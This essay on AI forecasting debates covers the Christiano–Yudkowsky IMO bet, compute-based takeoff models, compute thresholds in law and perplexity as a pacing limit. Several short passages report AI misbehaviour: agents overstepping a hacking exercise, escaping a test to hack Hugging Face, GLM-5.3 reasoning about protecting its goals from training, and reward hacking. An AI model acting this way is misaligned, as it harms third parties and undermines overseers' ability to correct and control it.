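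No money was at stake. Yudkowsky had given a gold medal twice the probability Christiano had, so a gold would be a reason to double the weight of Yudkowsky's judgement relative to Christiano's. Without a gold, the relative weight of Christiano's judgement would rise by only about 10%, because Christiano had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky 84%. Christiano later withdrew his recommendation to adjust the weights this way, since neither of them had thought very carefully about the question.

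He also said that a gold medal might lead him to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and that of an abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%. But he considered theorem proving a weak test of their deeper disagreement, because it had little economic value, few people had invested in it, and there was hardly any trend to extrapolate.

Google DeepMind won a silver medal at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) with 28 points out of 42, though its system took longer than the contest allows. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points, the minimum for gold. Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced Google's result in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, and the IMO's president confirmed the score. OpenAI had three former medallists grade its proofs, and *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025) reproduces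 its statement that the model worked under the same rules as the contestants.

Both systems solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth. Yudkowsky therefore won the bet on gold, but the event Christiano had given a 4% chance didn't happen. A commenter on the original post reported that Christiano had confirmed the result.

Before the 2025 contest, someone who was evidently Christiano posted a long statement on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a play-money betting market on Manifold. He wrote that public AI progress in mathematics since 2021 had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He attributed his early overconfidence to a habit of overestimating how hard tasks in one's own field are for machines. He had also expected that if an AI won gold, it would probably be a traditional theorem prover, in a year when the medal required few points. The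 winners were general language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language.

The medal is better evidence about dates than about takeoff. Two competing companies got the same score at the same contest, a year after one of them had won silver, which looks a lot like Christiano's picture of many people improving a technology together. But according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), the result surprised even many researchers at OpenAI, where a small team had pursued an idea that few others believed in. That is closer to what Yudkowsky expected.

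Yudkowsky gave gold a 16% chance, so he also thought it probably wouldn't happen. The median public forecast for an AI gold medal was 2043 in July 2021 and 2029 a year later. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that earlier systems could already solve problems about as hard as the five solved in 2025. If so, most of the surprise should have come before the medal.

### The predictions in late 2026

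Several of the smaller forecasts from the debates can now be checked. Christiano made nearly all of them, so he had more chances to be wrong.

| Prediction in 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Christiano: Nvidia will lose its large markup and do worse than other companies exposed to AI | Wrong so far. Its profits soared |
| Christiano: Codex will earn under $10 million a year at first, then double annually | Much too low for AI coding tools as a whole, which were earning billions by late 2025 |
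| Christiano: machine translation in 2024 will match a good bilingual speaker typing in real time | About right |
| Christiano: one chance in three that Tesla has full self-driving in 2024 | It didn't. Drivers still had to supervise |
| Christiano: investment in AI will rise rapidly, eventually to trillions of dollars | Right about the direction. Companies now spend hundreds of billions a year |
| Yudkowsky: a big jump in income is likelier in a lightly regulated industry such as coding | Right so far |

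Christiano's worst errors were about size and speed. He was mostly right about the general pattern, in which coding assistants started out poor and gradually improved while the field attracted heavy investment. Yudkowsky had thought his own view practically ruled out spending and revenue in the trillions, and that prediction now looks doubtful.

Measured ability has also improved fairly steadily on METR's time horizons, though the doubling time has become very short. But steady improvement can still produce sudden results. Within months, OpenAI's models went from never breaking into the AI Security Institute's simulated network to doing so on every completed attempt. Anyone tracking only successes on that network would have had no warning. Christiano would point to the steady progress on other tasks, while Yudkowsky would point out that this progress mattered little until a model could get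 all the way into the network.

Yudkowsky and Christiano's main disagreement about output remains untested. World growth is still in the low single digits, as Yudkowsky expected for the period before AGI, but Christiano didn't predict a boom by 2026 either. The disagreement may be tested soon if the AI Futures Project is right that AI will probably be able to replace the best AI researchers in 2027. If growth stayed near 3% until the end of 2028 and output then doubled during 2029, takeoff would be fast by Christiano's definition, even if the AI systems had improved smoothly.

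AI's progress in science gives some support to Ngo's idea of systems that are very useful before they are deadly. When the Olympiad results came out, the mathematician Daniel Litt thought it obvious that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, wasn't clearly on the horizon. A proof made with AI followed in November 2026, so AI can do some of the hardest intellectual work without first becoming able to take over the world. Yudkowsky could reply that a proof in pure mathematics isn't a pivotal act, and nobody has yet used AI to perform one.

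There are also early signs of the problem Soares described with his laser. If the agents that attacked real targets in the AI Security Institute's hacking exercise did so knowingly, they treated the limits of the exercise as another obstacle. GLM-5.3's occasional reasoning about how to protect its objectives from training is even closer to the problem, because training is how people would correct a bad goal. Neither system was close to being capable of a pivotal act, so developers can still study this behaviour in models they can switch off.

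## Compute as the measure of AI progress after 2021

Yudkowsky and Christiano had argued about the speed of takeoff largely through analogies to chimpanzees, aeroplanes and nuclear chain reactions, whereas Davidson tried to calculate it. He had a working spreadsheet by December 2021 and shared a draft report on it in January 2023. Open Philanthropy published the report that June as *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. Like Cotra, he assumed that AI progress depends on the amount of effective compute used in training. Several later forecasting models are based on the same assumption. Lawmakers have used a simpler measure, raw training compute, to decide which AI models to regulate.

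### Davidson's model of takeoff

Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. He counted as cognitive any part of a job that people do with their brains or could do remotely, so even plumbing includes some. He weighted the tasks by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" meant that organisations would find it profitable to use the AI and could start within a year if they made it a priority. It also required enough chips to run all the copies needed.

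He admitted that 20% was a fairly arbitrary starting point. AI might reach 5% through one or two successes such as driving, and by 50% it might already have transformed the world. World output was about $100 trillion a year and about half of it went to workers, so automating 20% of their work would be worth around $10 trillion a year. He thought the AI of the time could automate less than 1%.

The model uses a simple formula for the largest training run:

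effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Software here means the efficiency of training methods compared with 2020. As in Cotra's forecast, better methods reduce the computation AGI needs.

He then estimated how long takeoff would last by dividing a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20% of them. His best guess was 10,000 times as much, but the evidence was weak, and he considered anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible. If AI can't yet do 20% of tasks, this distance must be smaller than the distance from existing models to AGI. For example, if AGI needs only 1,000 times the effective compute of the largest run so far, the distance must be less than 1,000-fold.

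To estimate the speed, Davidson first assumed that nobody put the new AI systems to work. Effective compute would grow about fivefold a year at first, then about two and a half-fold once the largest training run used so many of the world's AI chips that its share could hardly rise. At an average of half an order of magnitude a year, crossing the gap would take eight years. A more careful calculation that included some bottlenecks this one ignores gave twelve years.

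In Davidson's full model, AI takes over some of the research on software and chips, so both improve faster. It also raises economic output, which gives companies more to spend on training, and the better AI that results takes over more of the research. If AI does half the tasks in every research project almost instantly and researchers concentrate on the rest, they can finish about twice as many projects. If AI does 90% of the tasks, they can finish ten times as many. Davidson's equations give smaller gains because some tasks hold up others and improvements get harder to find, but the feedback still cuts takeoff from twelve years to five.

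Finally, he ran the model many times with different combinations of inputs. This shortened the median to about four years, because if AGI is easy to train, the gap must be small. Allowing for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work brought the median down to about three.

| Calculation | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Human effort only, simple version | 8 |
| Human effort only, with more bottlenecks | 12 |
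| With AI helping research and growth | 5 |
| Median over many combinations of inputs | 3 |

A tenth of the runs took less than ten months and a tenth took more than twelve years. Davidson's own median was also three years, but his range was wider, with a 10% chance of less than about four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years. He widened the range using his own judgment because the model leaves out sudden discoveries and delays in putting AI to use.

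The model also gave a median date of 2043 for AGI, compared with 2053 in Cotra's framework using the same distribution of training requirements. Its date was earlier because Davidson expected companies to spend more on the largest run, included the help from AI, and allowed developers to get more out of a model by running it on enormous amounts of computation. He expected superintelligence less than a year after AGI, because training methods were already doubling in efficiency about once a year and he expected AGI to increase the research effort more than tenfold.

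Three years from useful AI to complete automation falls between Christiano's view and Yudkowsky's, since progress is smooth but leaves people little time to react. But Davidson assumed the smoothness by having ability rise continuously with effective compute, so his model produces a very abrupt takeoff only with a small gap or very strong feedback. The model also leaves out shortages of data or training environments, and it can't forecast when AI will be good at deceiving people, an ability that worried Yudkowsky more than the share of tasks AI could do.

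### Later models

Jaime Sevilla, Eduardo Infante Roldán and others at Epoch AI turned Davidson's model into code and built a website where anyone could change the inputs. Epoch AI started in 2022, and Open Philanthropy became one of its main funders. It collects data on training compute, spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress, which Cotra had spent relatively little time on. Open Philanthropy therefore helped pay for the data that later showed where Cotra's forecast had gone wrong.

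In 2025 Epoch AI released its own model, GATE, an integrated assessment model. Economists developed this type of model to study climate change by combining a model of a physical process with a model of the economy. In GATE, investment pays for computation and research, effective compute determines which tasks AI can automate, and automation produces more output to invest.

GATE differs from Davidson's model mainly in how investment is decided. Davidson specified how fast it would rise, while GATE's investors look ahead and choose the spending that gives people the best consumption over time. If full automation would be enormously valuable, they start paying for it years in advance. With the default settings, they spend far more on AI in 2025 than real companies did. Real investors may have been too timid, or the model may leave out good reasons for caution, such as doubt about whether a huge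 training run will work. GATE's users also still have to specify how much effective compute full automation takes, a number Cotra had guessed from comparisons with brains.

The AI Futures Project's model, published at the end of 2025, avoids this guess. It uses METR's time horizons to estimate how the length of the tasks AI can complete rises with effective compute. The forecaster then chooses a time horizon at which AI could replace a company's programmers. From there the model works much like Davidson's. Automated programmers speed up research, which produces better AI. The AI also gets better at choosing which experiments to run, until it surpasses the best human researchers.

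Forecasting from METR's time-horizon trend is an improvement because each new model METR tests adds evidence about the trend, while new models provide little evidence about whether AGI needs ten times the computation of a brain. But the forecaster still has to guess how long a time horizon AGI requires, and METR's tasks are tidier than most real work.

All these models treat a better method as multiplying the value of every FLOP by the same amount, although many methods help more in larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the problem with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which only part of a network works on each input. This design might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP but four times as efficient at 10^25. If companies increase their training compute after discovering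 the method, they may credit it with a fourfold gain that they wouldn't have got without the extra compute.

This matters for whether AI could rapidly improve its own software while the number of chips stayed about the same. Davidson thinks the error is probably small, because companies seem to measure progress over short periods. In another invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the second model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the new methods look about 3.3 times as efficient. If the company compares both sets of methods at the 2025 scale, the new ones might be only 2.5 times as efficient. Davidson wants AI companies to publish the real figures.

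### Laws that count operations

Governments have mostly used the total number of operations in training, with no adjustment for better methods.

| Law or order | Threshold | What developers must do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Tell the government about training and safety tests | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
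| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | Assess and reduce "systemic risk", and report serious incidents | These duties began in August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | Publish safety information and report serious incidents | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | 10^26 | Similar to California's | Enacted |

Illinois has also enacted a law on the most powerful models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European compute threshold creates a presumption of risk, so a company can argue that its model is less risky than presumed, and the European Commission can regulate a model below the threshold. California puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

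Thresholds of this kind are practical because developers can estimate how much computation a model will take before they start training it, and because the rules don't burden small companies that could never afford so much. Critics said early on that a model's size was a poor guide to its danger. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter California bill that also used a threshold of 10^26 operations. He warned that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give people a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold but lighter duties.

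A compute threshold also determines only which developers and models a law covers. In 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). That threshold depends mainly on harm, so a better measure of the models' power wouldn't have helped. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the hack it asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

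The documents that set these thresholds don't show that Open Philanthropy's reports influenced them. The executive order doesn't cite the reports or explain the choice of 10^26. The preamble to the EU AI Act describes training compute as one approximation of a model's capabilities, but doesn't cite the reports either. Policymakers could have got the idea from other work, such as a well-known 2020 study by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, which showed that language models improve predictably as developers train them with more computation.

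The evidence of contact between people is better, but it doesn't show that anyone chose a threshold because of Cotra's or Davidson's calculations. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, hosted Davidson's presentation of his draft takeoff report in March 2023, seven months before the executive order (GovAI, *Tom Davidson on What a Compute-centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*). *Politico* reported in December 2023 that the RAND Corporation, a think tank that Open Philanthropy funded, had helped to draft the order. Two of the people who wrote *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of SB 53, now work at Coefficient Giving, but they joined after finishing their work on it. Open Philanthropy probably had some influence on American policy through its grants.

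Their work gives a reason to distrust a fixed compute threshold. If methods improve threefold a year, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls 27-fold in three years. A developer in late 2026 could then match a 10^26-operation model from late 2023 with about 4 × 10^24 operations, below even the European threshold. At the newer estimate of sixfold a year, the developer would need only about 5 × 10^23.

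A legislator could reply that the law aims to regulate the most advanced models of the day, and that old abilities matter less once everyone has them. This argument holds as long as the most advanced models keep using more computation than the threshold.

### Less computation than outsiders thought

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, said that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 operations to train, and many had taken considerably less. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 gives a detailed account in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, added that people usually overestimate how much computation Anthropic's models take. The total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens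 whatever earns a good score.

Judged by compute alone, most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall outside the California and New York definitions, although the company is still covered if it has trained any model above the threshold. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in a single training run. Anthropic had been asking lawmakers since June to lower the threshold to 10^25. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, they would offset that tenfold cut in about two years.

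Kaplan still calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Companies need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning, even when no single run is especially large. A law that counts the operations in one run misses much of this work. It also misses the computation used to run a finished model, although reasoning models give better answers with more of it.

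His figures count less against the idea of effective compute. If training compute had grown 3.6-fold a year since GPT-3, as in the figures Alexander used, the largest runs of 2026 would take about 7 × 10^26 operations. Most Claude models took less than a sixth of that. If outsiders have overestimated how much compute leading models used, they have probably also underestimated how much of the improvement came from better methods.

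By a rough conversion, if methods became three times as efficient each year from 2020 to 2026, 10^26 operations in 2026 would be equivalent to about 7 × 10^28 with 2020 methods. If they became six times as efficient each year, the equivalent would be about 5 × 10^30. Cotra's lifetime anchor had a median of 10^28, and her short-horizon anchor had a median of 10^31. Models that can finish software tasks lasting a day or more therefore seem to have needed only the amounts of compute at the low end of her range.

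Some readers thought the news was terrible for international agreements on AI, because many proposals rely on monitoring large groups of chips. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) discusses one such proposal, Plan A, which would make algorithmic advances public on the theory that inspectors would be watching every data centre big enough to exploit them. If frontier models take so little computation, smaller, unmonitored data centres might soon be dangerous, or might be already. Another reader concluded that a pause in development couldn't last as long as Plan A's designers hoped, because secret projects would be easier than they had assumed.

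Vladimir Nesov, who often writes about training costs, was less worried. He pointed out that a claim about "most" Claude models allows for the largest, such as Fable and Mythos, to have used more compute. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and methods have since become three times as efficient, a rival would still need 10^26 to match it. These figures are guesses, but his point is fair. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second at full speed and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so a run of 10^26 operations would need about 29,000 chips for 100 days. A project that size is hard to hide. If methods became ten times as efficient, it would need only 2,900 chips and be much easier to hide.

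A shortage of data could also have kept added computation from making models more capable. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the available stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. Davidson's model doesn't account for such a shortage. So far a shortage hasn't stopped progress, and by the companies' own measurements, models have recently been improving at predicting text much faster than before.

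### OpenAI's alternative

Those measurements came out because of a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. On 22 November 2026, he argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies should compare their models by *perplexity* instead of computation. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a better model has a lower number. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called *loss*.

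Companies can measure perplexity after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and before reinforcement learning. Pachocki suggested that they agree on a series of limits. No company would train a model past the next limit until that company could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

Perplexity has an advantage over a count of operations because it falls when developers find better methods or data as well as when they buy more chips. It comes close to measuring what Cotra and Davidson meant by effective compute, without requiring an estimate of how fast methods are improving. Pachocki also argued that it doesn't max out as ordinary benchmarks do, and that it could provide early warning of new abilities before anyone has designed a test for them.

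Cotra, who by then worked at METR, welcomed the proposal and called perplexity "a natural metric to track", as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Two days after OpenAI published its numbers, she and her colleagues analysed them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). The loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, but since February 2026 it had fallen seven times as fast, at a rate of about 0.156 a year.

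It's harder to say what the acceleration means. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, hadn't accelerated nearly as much. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of OpenAI's graph was partly an artefact, because OpenAI had tested its models on a small sample of its own code, and recent models train more on code than older ones did. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and test, provide some evidence against that explanation. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found similar results when measuring perplexity on code, web pages and other text.

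### Kaplan's objections and the replies

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) praised OpenAI for publishing its loss figures and responded with Anthropic's. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a loss of 0.279 in February 2025, and Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model, had reached 0.237. An unreleased model from November 2026 was at 0.225. These figures can't be compared with OpenAI's because the companies used different text. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but objects to using it alone as a limit.

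His main objection is that it misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. The scores below come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is clearly more capable. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

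Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, he estimated that capability scores rose 6.9 points a year when perplexity stayed the same, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. If the same holds for the leading companies, the limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

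Ivanov points out that halving it would still be better than nothing and might be about right. But the estimate comes from a period when companies were free to improve pretraining. With a limit in place, companies would move money and researchers into reinforcement learning, so progress at a fixed perplexity would probably speed up.

Kaplan also worries that companies could make their perplexity look worse on purpose. They could change how training ends, or train the model partly on a different objective, and still get an equally good product after reinforcement learning. Customers don't pay for low perplexity, so this would cost almost nothing. Ivanov gives an extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be arbitrarily capable. It would be much harder for a company to fake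 a low score on tests of its finished product's abilities, since it would have to sell a worse product or lie.

His last objection is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning on smaller models, which he thinks is more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and a mistake in how one of them awards points can teach a model to raise its score in ways nobody intended. On an automated test of misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, four recent Claude models scored 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67, and the largest model scored 2.67.

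That is thin support for the claim, because there are only four models and the one with the best score, Fable 5.2, was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested. OpenAI has a reasonable opposing worry that models with better pretraining can do more without writing their reasoning down, which leaves people less to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects the AI systems that do the monitoring to improve as well.

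He proposes using several measures together. Companies would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the strongest unreleased models. Mowshowitz had complained a few days earlier that Anthropic preferred tests of capability but hadn't named a concrete alternative to perplexity. This proposal at least begins to answer him, but it is harder to turn into a rule because the companies would have to agree on what to do when the measures conflict.

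Yudkowsky responded to OpenAI's graph by saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. The same is true of effective compute. Davidson needed to know how much more of it would take AI from performing 20% of cognitive tasks to performing all of them, and he guessed four orders of magnitude, with a range of one to eight. Perplexity can be measured much more precisely than effective compute, but a company that knows its next model's perplexity still has to test the model to find out what work it can do.

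## Effects on funding and on opinion among people working on AI risk

Open Philanthropy's researchers knew that few people would read their six reports closely. In 2021 Karnofsky published a much shorter version, a series of blog posts called "The Most Important Century", which combined the reports into one argument. The series argued that AI might automate most scientific and technological research, and that growth could then explode as Davidson had described, bringing centuries of change within a few decades. Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts suggested that this might well begin before 2100, so people alive today could have an unusually large influence on humanity's whole future. Carlsmith says the series summarises and expands on much of the team's research.

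Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. His median was ten years later than Cotra's. He disclosed that Open Philanthropy, which he co-led, had produced several of the analyses he cited. Elsewhere in the series he admitted that his claims lacked the kind of strong expert consensus that supports acting on climate change.

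In late 2022 Karnofsky wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone highly confident about whether AI would take over, by which he meant putting the odds under 10% or over 90%. Readers in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* traced the remark to a post from August of that year, before ChatGPT came out. In the same discussion Karnofsky seems to confirm that this had been his own range for most of the period, and says that by 2025 he would have lowered the top end to perhaps 50%. Carlsmith's original estimate of 5% is below the range, but his revised estimate is within it.

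That 5% was also low compared with estimates from people who worked on the problem. Bensinger surveyed them in 2021, and their median estimate was a 30% existential risk from AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. The comparison is loose, because Carlsmith counted only catastrophes before 2070, and people are more likely to work on AI risk if they already think it is high. Some people in the field were optimistic. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), Shah guessed very roughly a 90% chance of avoiding disaster even if people worried about the long-term future did nothing more.

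### The Future Fund's prize

The strongest written evidence that the reports influenced a funder comes from the FTX Future Fund rather than Open Philanthropy itself. In September 2022 the fund offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that changed its mind about AI. It had already spent tens of millions of dollars in the area and said that better answers could change how it gave away hundreds of millions.

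Nick Beckstead of the Future Fund explained how it arrived at its probabilities. He found Carlsmith's estimates of the risk of catastrophe reasonable, though he thought the final figure was perhaps somewhat low. For the date of AGI, he blended several rough models. He started from a prior like Davidson's, which gives an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. He then treated the computation AGI needs as equally likely to be any order of magnitude between what the brain uses and a few orders of magnitude less than what evolution used, and noted that Cotra had studied this more deeply and reached a similar result. Progress in deep learning kept him from ruling out AGI within five to ten years, but it didn't move him far from these models. He admitted that he cited Open Philanthropy heavily, partly because he knew its work well.

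The fund also offered $200,000 for a new standard reference on any of its questions. Its examples of older work that would have qualified included Cotra's report, Carlsmith's report on risk, Karnofsky's series, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and an essay by Yudkowsky. The largest prizes were for work that would shift the fund's probability estimates.

| Claim | Fund's probability | To win $500,000, move it to | To win $1.5 million, move it |
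|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control over it causes an existential catastrophe | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% | No prize |

The fund offered prizes for arguments in both directions, but sceptics had an easier task. Moving someone from 15% to 75% takes evidence 17 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Moving them from 15% to 3% takes evidence only about six times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. The gap is smaller for the $500,000 prizes, and for AGI by 2100 only a sceptic could win one. The imbalance was probably an unintended result of choosing round numbers.

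The fund expected some entrants to doubt that people who had spent so much on AI would admit to a mistake. It therefore planned to have superforecasters chosen by Good Judgment review some entries, with extra prizes for people the fund had wrongly passed over. But FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind the fund, went bankrupt that November and the fund's staff resigned. Beckstead added a note saying that it now seemed very unlikely anyone would be paid.

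### Open Philanthropy's contest

Open Philanthropy didn't want the entrants' work to go to waste, so it announced a smaller contest of its own. Entrants could address either the probability of AGI by 2043 or the probability that, if AGI arrived by 2070, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe from losing control of it. Two-thirds of an essay's score depended on how far it changed the judges' beliefs, and the rest on how well it clarified the concepts.

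The judges were anonymous employees from both the global health team and the long-term future team. According to Open Philanthropy, their probabilities ranged from about 10% to 45% for AGI by 2043, and from about 5% to 50% for catastrophe. Carlsmith's original premises imply a risk of about 8% once the dangerous systems are possible and affordable to build, which is near the bottom of the judges' range for catastrophe.

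The contest drew 135 entries. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, named six winners.

| Prize | Winner | Argument | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | Financial markets don't expect transformative AI within 30 years | Later AI, if the markets are right |
| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | Human evolution is no evidence that an AI's abilities will suddenly outrun its alignment | Lower risk |
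| $37,500 | David Wheaton | An AI is less than 1% likely, by default, to pretend to be aligned | Lower risk |
| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | Groups of comparable past cases give a starting estimate of the risk | Lower risk than the judges believed |
| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | AI that learns by imitating people probably poses no existential danger | Lower risk, for one kind of AI |
| $25,000 | Alex Bates | Taking proper account of uncertainty lowers the estimated risk | Lower risk |

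The contest awarded $225,000 in total, according to the official grant record, Good Ventures' *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023). Essays about risk received $175,000, and the one essay about AI timelines received $50,000.

Halperin, Mazlish and Chow argued that if investors expected AI either to make everyone very rich or to kill them within a few decades, they would have less reason to save, and interest rates would be high. Rates weren't high, so either the markets were wrong or such AI was a long way off. Mowshowitz replied that their essay showed only that interest rates didn't reflect the possibility of such AI. Other readers thought this was obvious, since investors rarely talked about AGI. One pointed out that rates might even fall if AI made people keener to invest. These are good objections. Market prices are useful evidence when many investors have studied a question, and few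 seem to have studied this one.

Bates combined many people's estimates by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives a few very high answers less influence than an ordinary average does. If three forecasters put the risk at 1%, 10% and 50%, their average is about 20%, but the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to about 9%. One reader argued that the essay should have used the average, which was 9.7% for Bates's data. Another defended the geometric mean because it has a better record in forecasting, but saw a worse problem in treating the answers at each stage of the argument as independent, which is the mistake behind the multiple-stage fallacy.

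### Whether the contest rewarded only optimists

Yudkowsky later complained that Open Philanthropy had predictably given all the money to critics who argued for longer timelines and lower risk. The winners did argue in that direction. Schukraft, replying to readers of the announcement, said it shouldn't be surprising that the winning essays were "more skeptical of AI risks than we are", because the judges were looking for the best challenges to their views. But an essay arguing that AI was nearer or more dangerous than the judges thought would also have challenged their views.

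Open Philanthropy gave a separate prize of $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a forecasting tournament whose results it called the best recent challenge to its worldview. The superforecasters in the tournament were less worried about AI than Open Philanthropy's staff and expected slower progress. This prize brought the total Open Philanthropy had paid for challenges to its views on AI to $300,000, all of it for work on the sceptical side.

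It is harder to say whether the judges were biased, because that depends on which essays people entered. If half of the good essays were sceptical, judges choosing six at random would pick only sceptical ones about one time in 64. If four in five were sceptical, they would do so about a quarter of the time. A contest that asks people to challenge an organisation known for worrying about AI may well attract mostly sceptics.

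Hobbhahn entered his critique of Cotra's model in the contest, but it didn't win. This is the most awkward case for the judges, because the critique pointed out the forecast's largest error in time to be useful, and the contest seems to have been meant for such essays.

Some readers took the contest results to mean that Open Philanthropy had become less worried about AI, and one was upset that this was happening just as the problem was becoming urgent. Schukraft answered that the winning essays hadn't moved the judges' views very much, which suggests that the contest had little effect on the organisation's beliefs, good or bad. The announcement also said that the judges sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected.

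Yudkowsky suspected that superforecasters, too, could guess which sort of disagreement Open Philanthropy wanted to hear. The tournament is poor evidence for this. It ended in October 2022, and Schukraft writes that Open Philanthropy hadn't funded it specifically. The organisation didn't recommend $6.3 million for the institute's future research until that December. A commenter also pointed out that the superforecasters had predicted far smaller training runs than Cotra had, so they were probably not trying to please the organisation that had published her report. Yudkowsky accepted that he should give more weight to the simpler explanation, that they were bad at forecasting AI.

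### Yudkowsky's charge

The complaint about the contest was part of a larger one. On 20 December 2025, Yudkowsky posted *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* on two forums and asked people to show him where he was wrong. He believed Open Philanthropy and its allies in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and time, had badly misjudged when AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. He gave Cotra's 30-year median and Carlsmith's 5% as examples. He thought these beliefs had determined what got funded, and that Open Philanthropy had promoted them over better ones.

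He compared the situation to a sinking steamship. Someone is shouting at the passengers to get into the lifeboats, and a few are starting to listen. Then a man in a much more expensive suit announces that, in his expert opinion, there is a 10% chance of the ship sinking as early as next week. By conceding that there is some danger, the man makes matters worse, because he persuades people that they can stay where they are.

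Yudkowsky also said he would change his mind if he saw evidence that, before ChatGPT, people who expected AI sooner or thought it more dangerous had controlled a substantial amount of money, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind their views. He said it wasn't enough that staff had been free to disagree in conversation or had written forum posts.

### What the written record shows

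The record supports Yudkowsky on what Open Philanthropy's best-known researchers believed in 2020 and 2021. Cotra's median estimate was about 2050 and Karnofsky's was 2060, which fits Yudkowsky's recollection that leaders who disagreed with Cotra mostly expected AI later than she did.

There is less evidence that these medians determined where the money went. Open Philanthropy was relying on Karnofsky's 2016 estimate of 10% when it funded OpenAI in 2017, three years before Cotra finished her draft. A funder can act on a 10% chance whether its median is 2040 or 2060, though a funder who thought the chance was 50% might have spent faster or on different things.

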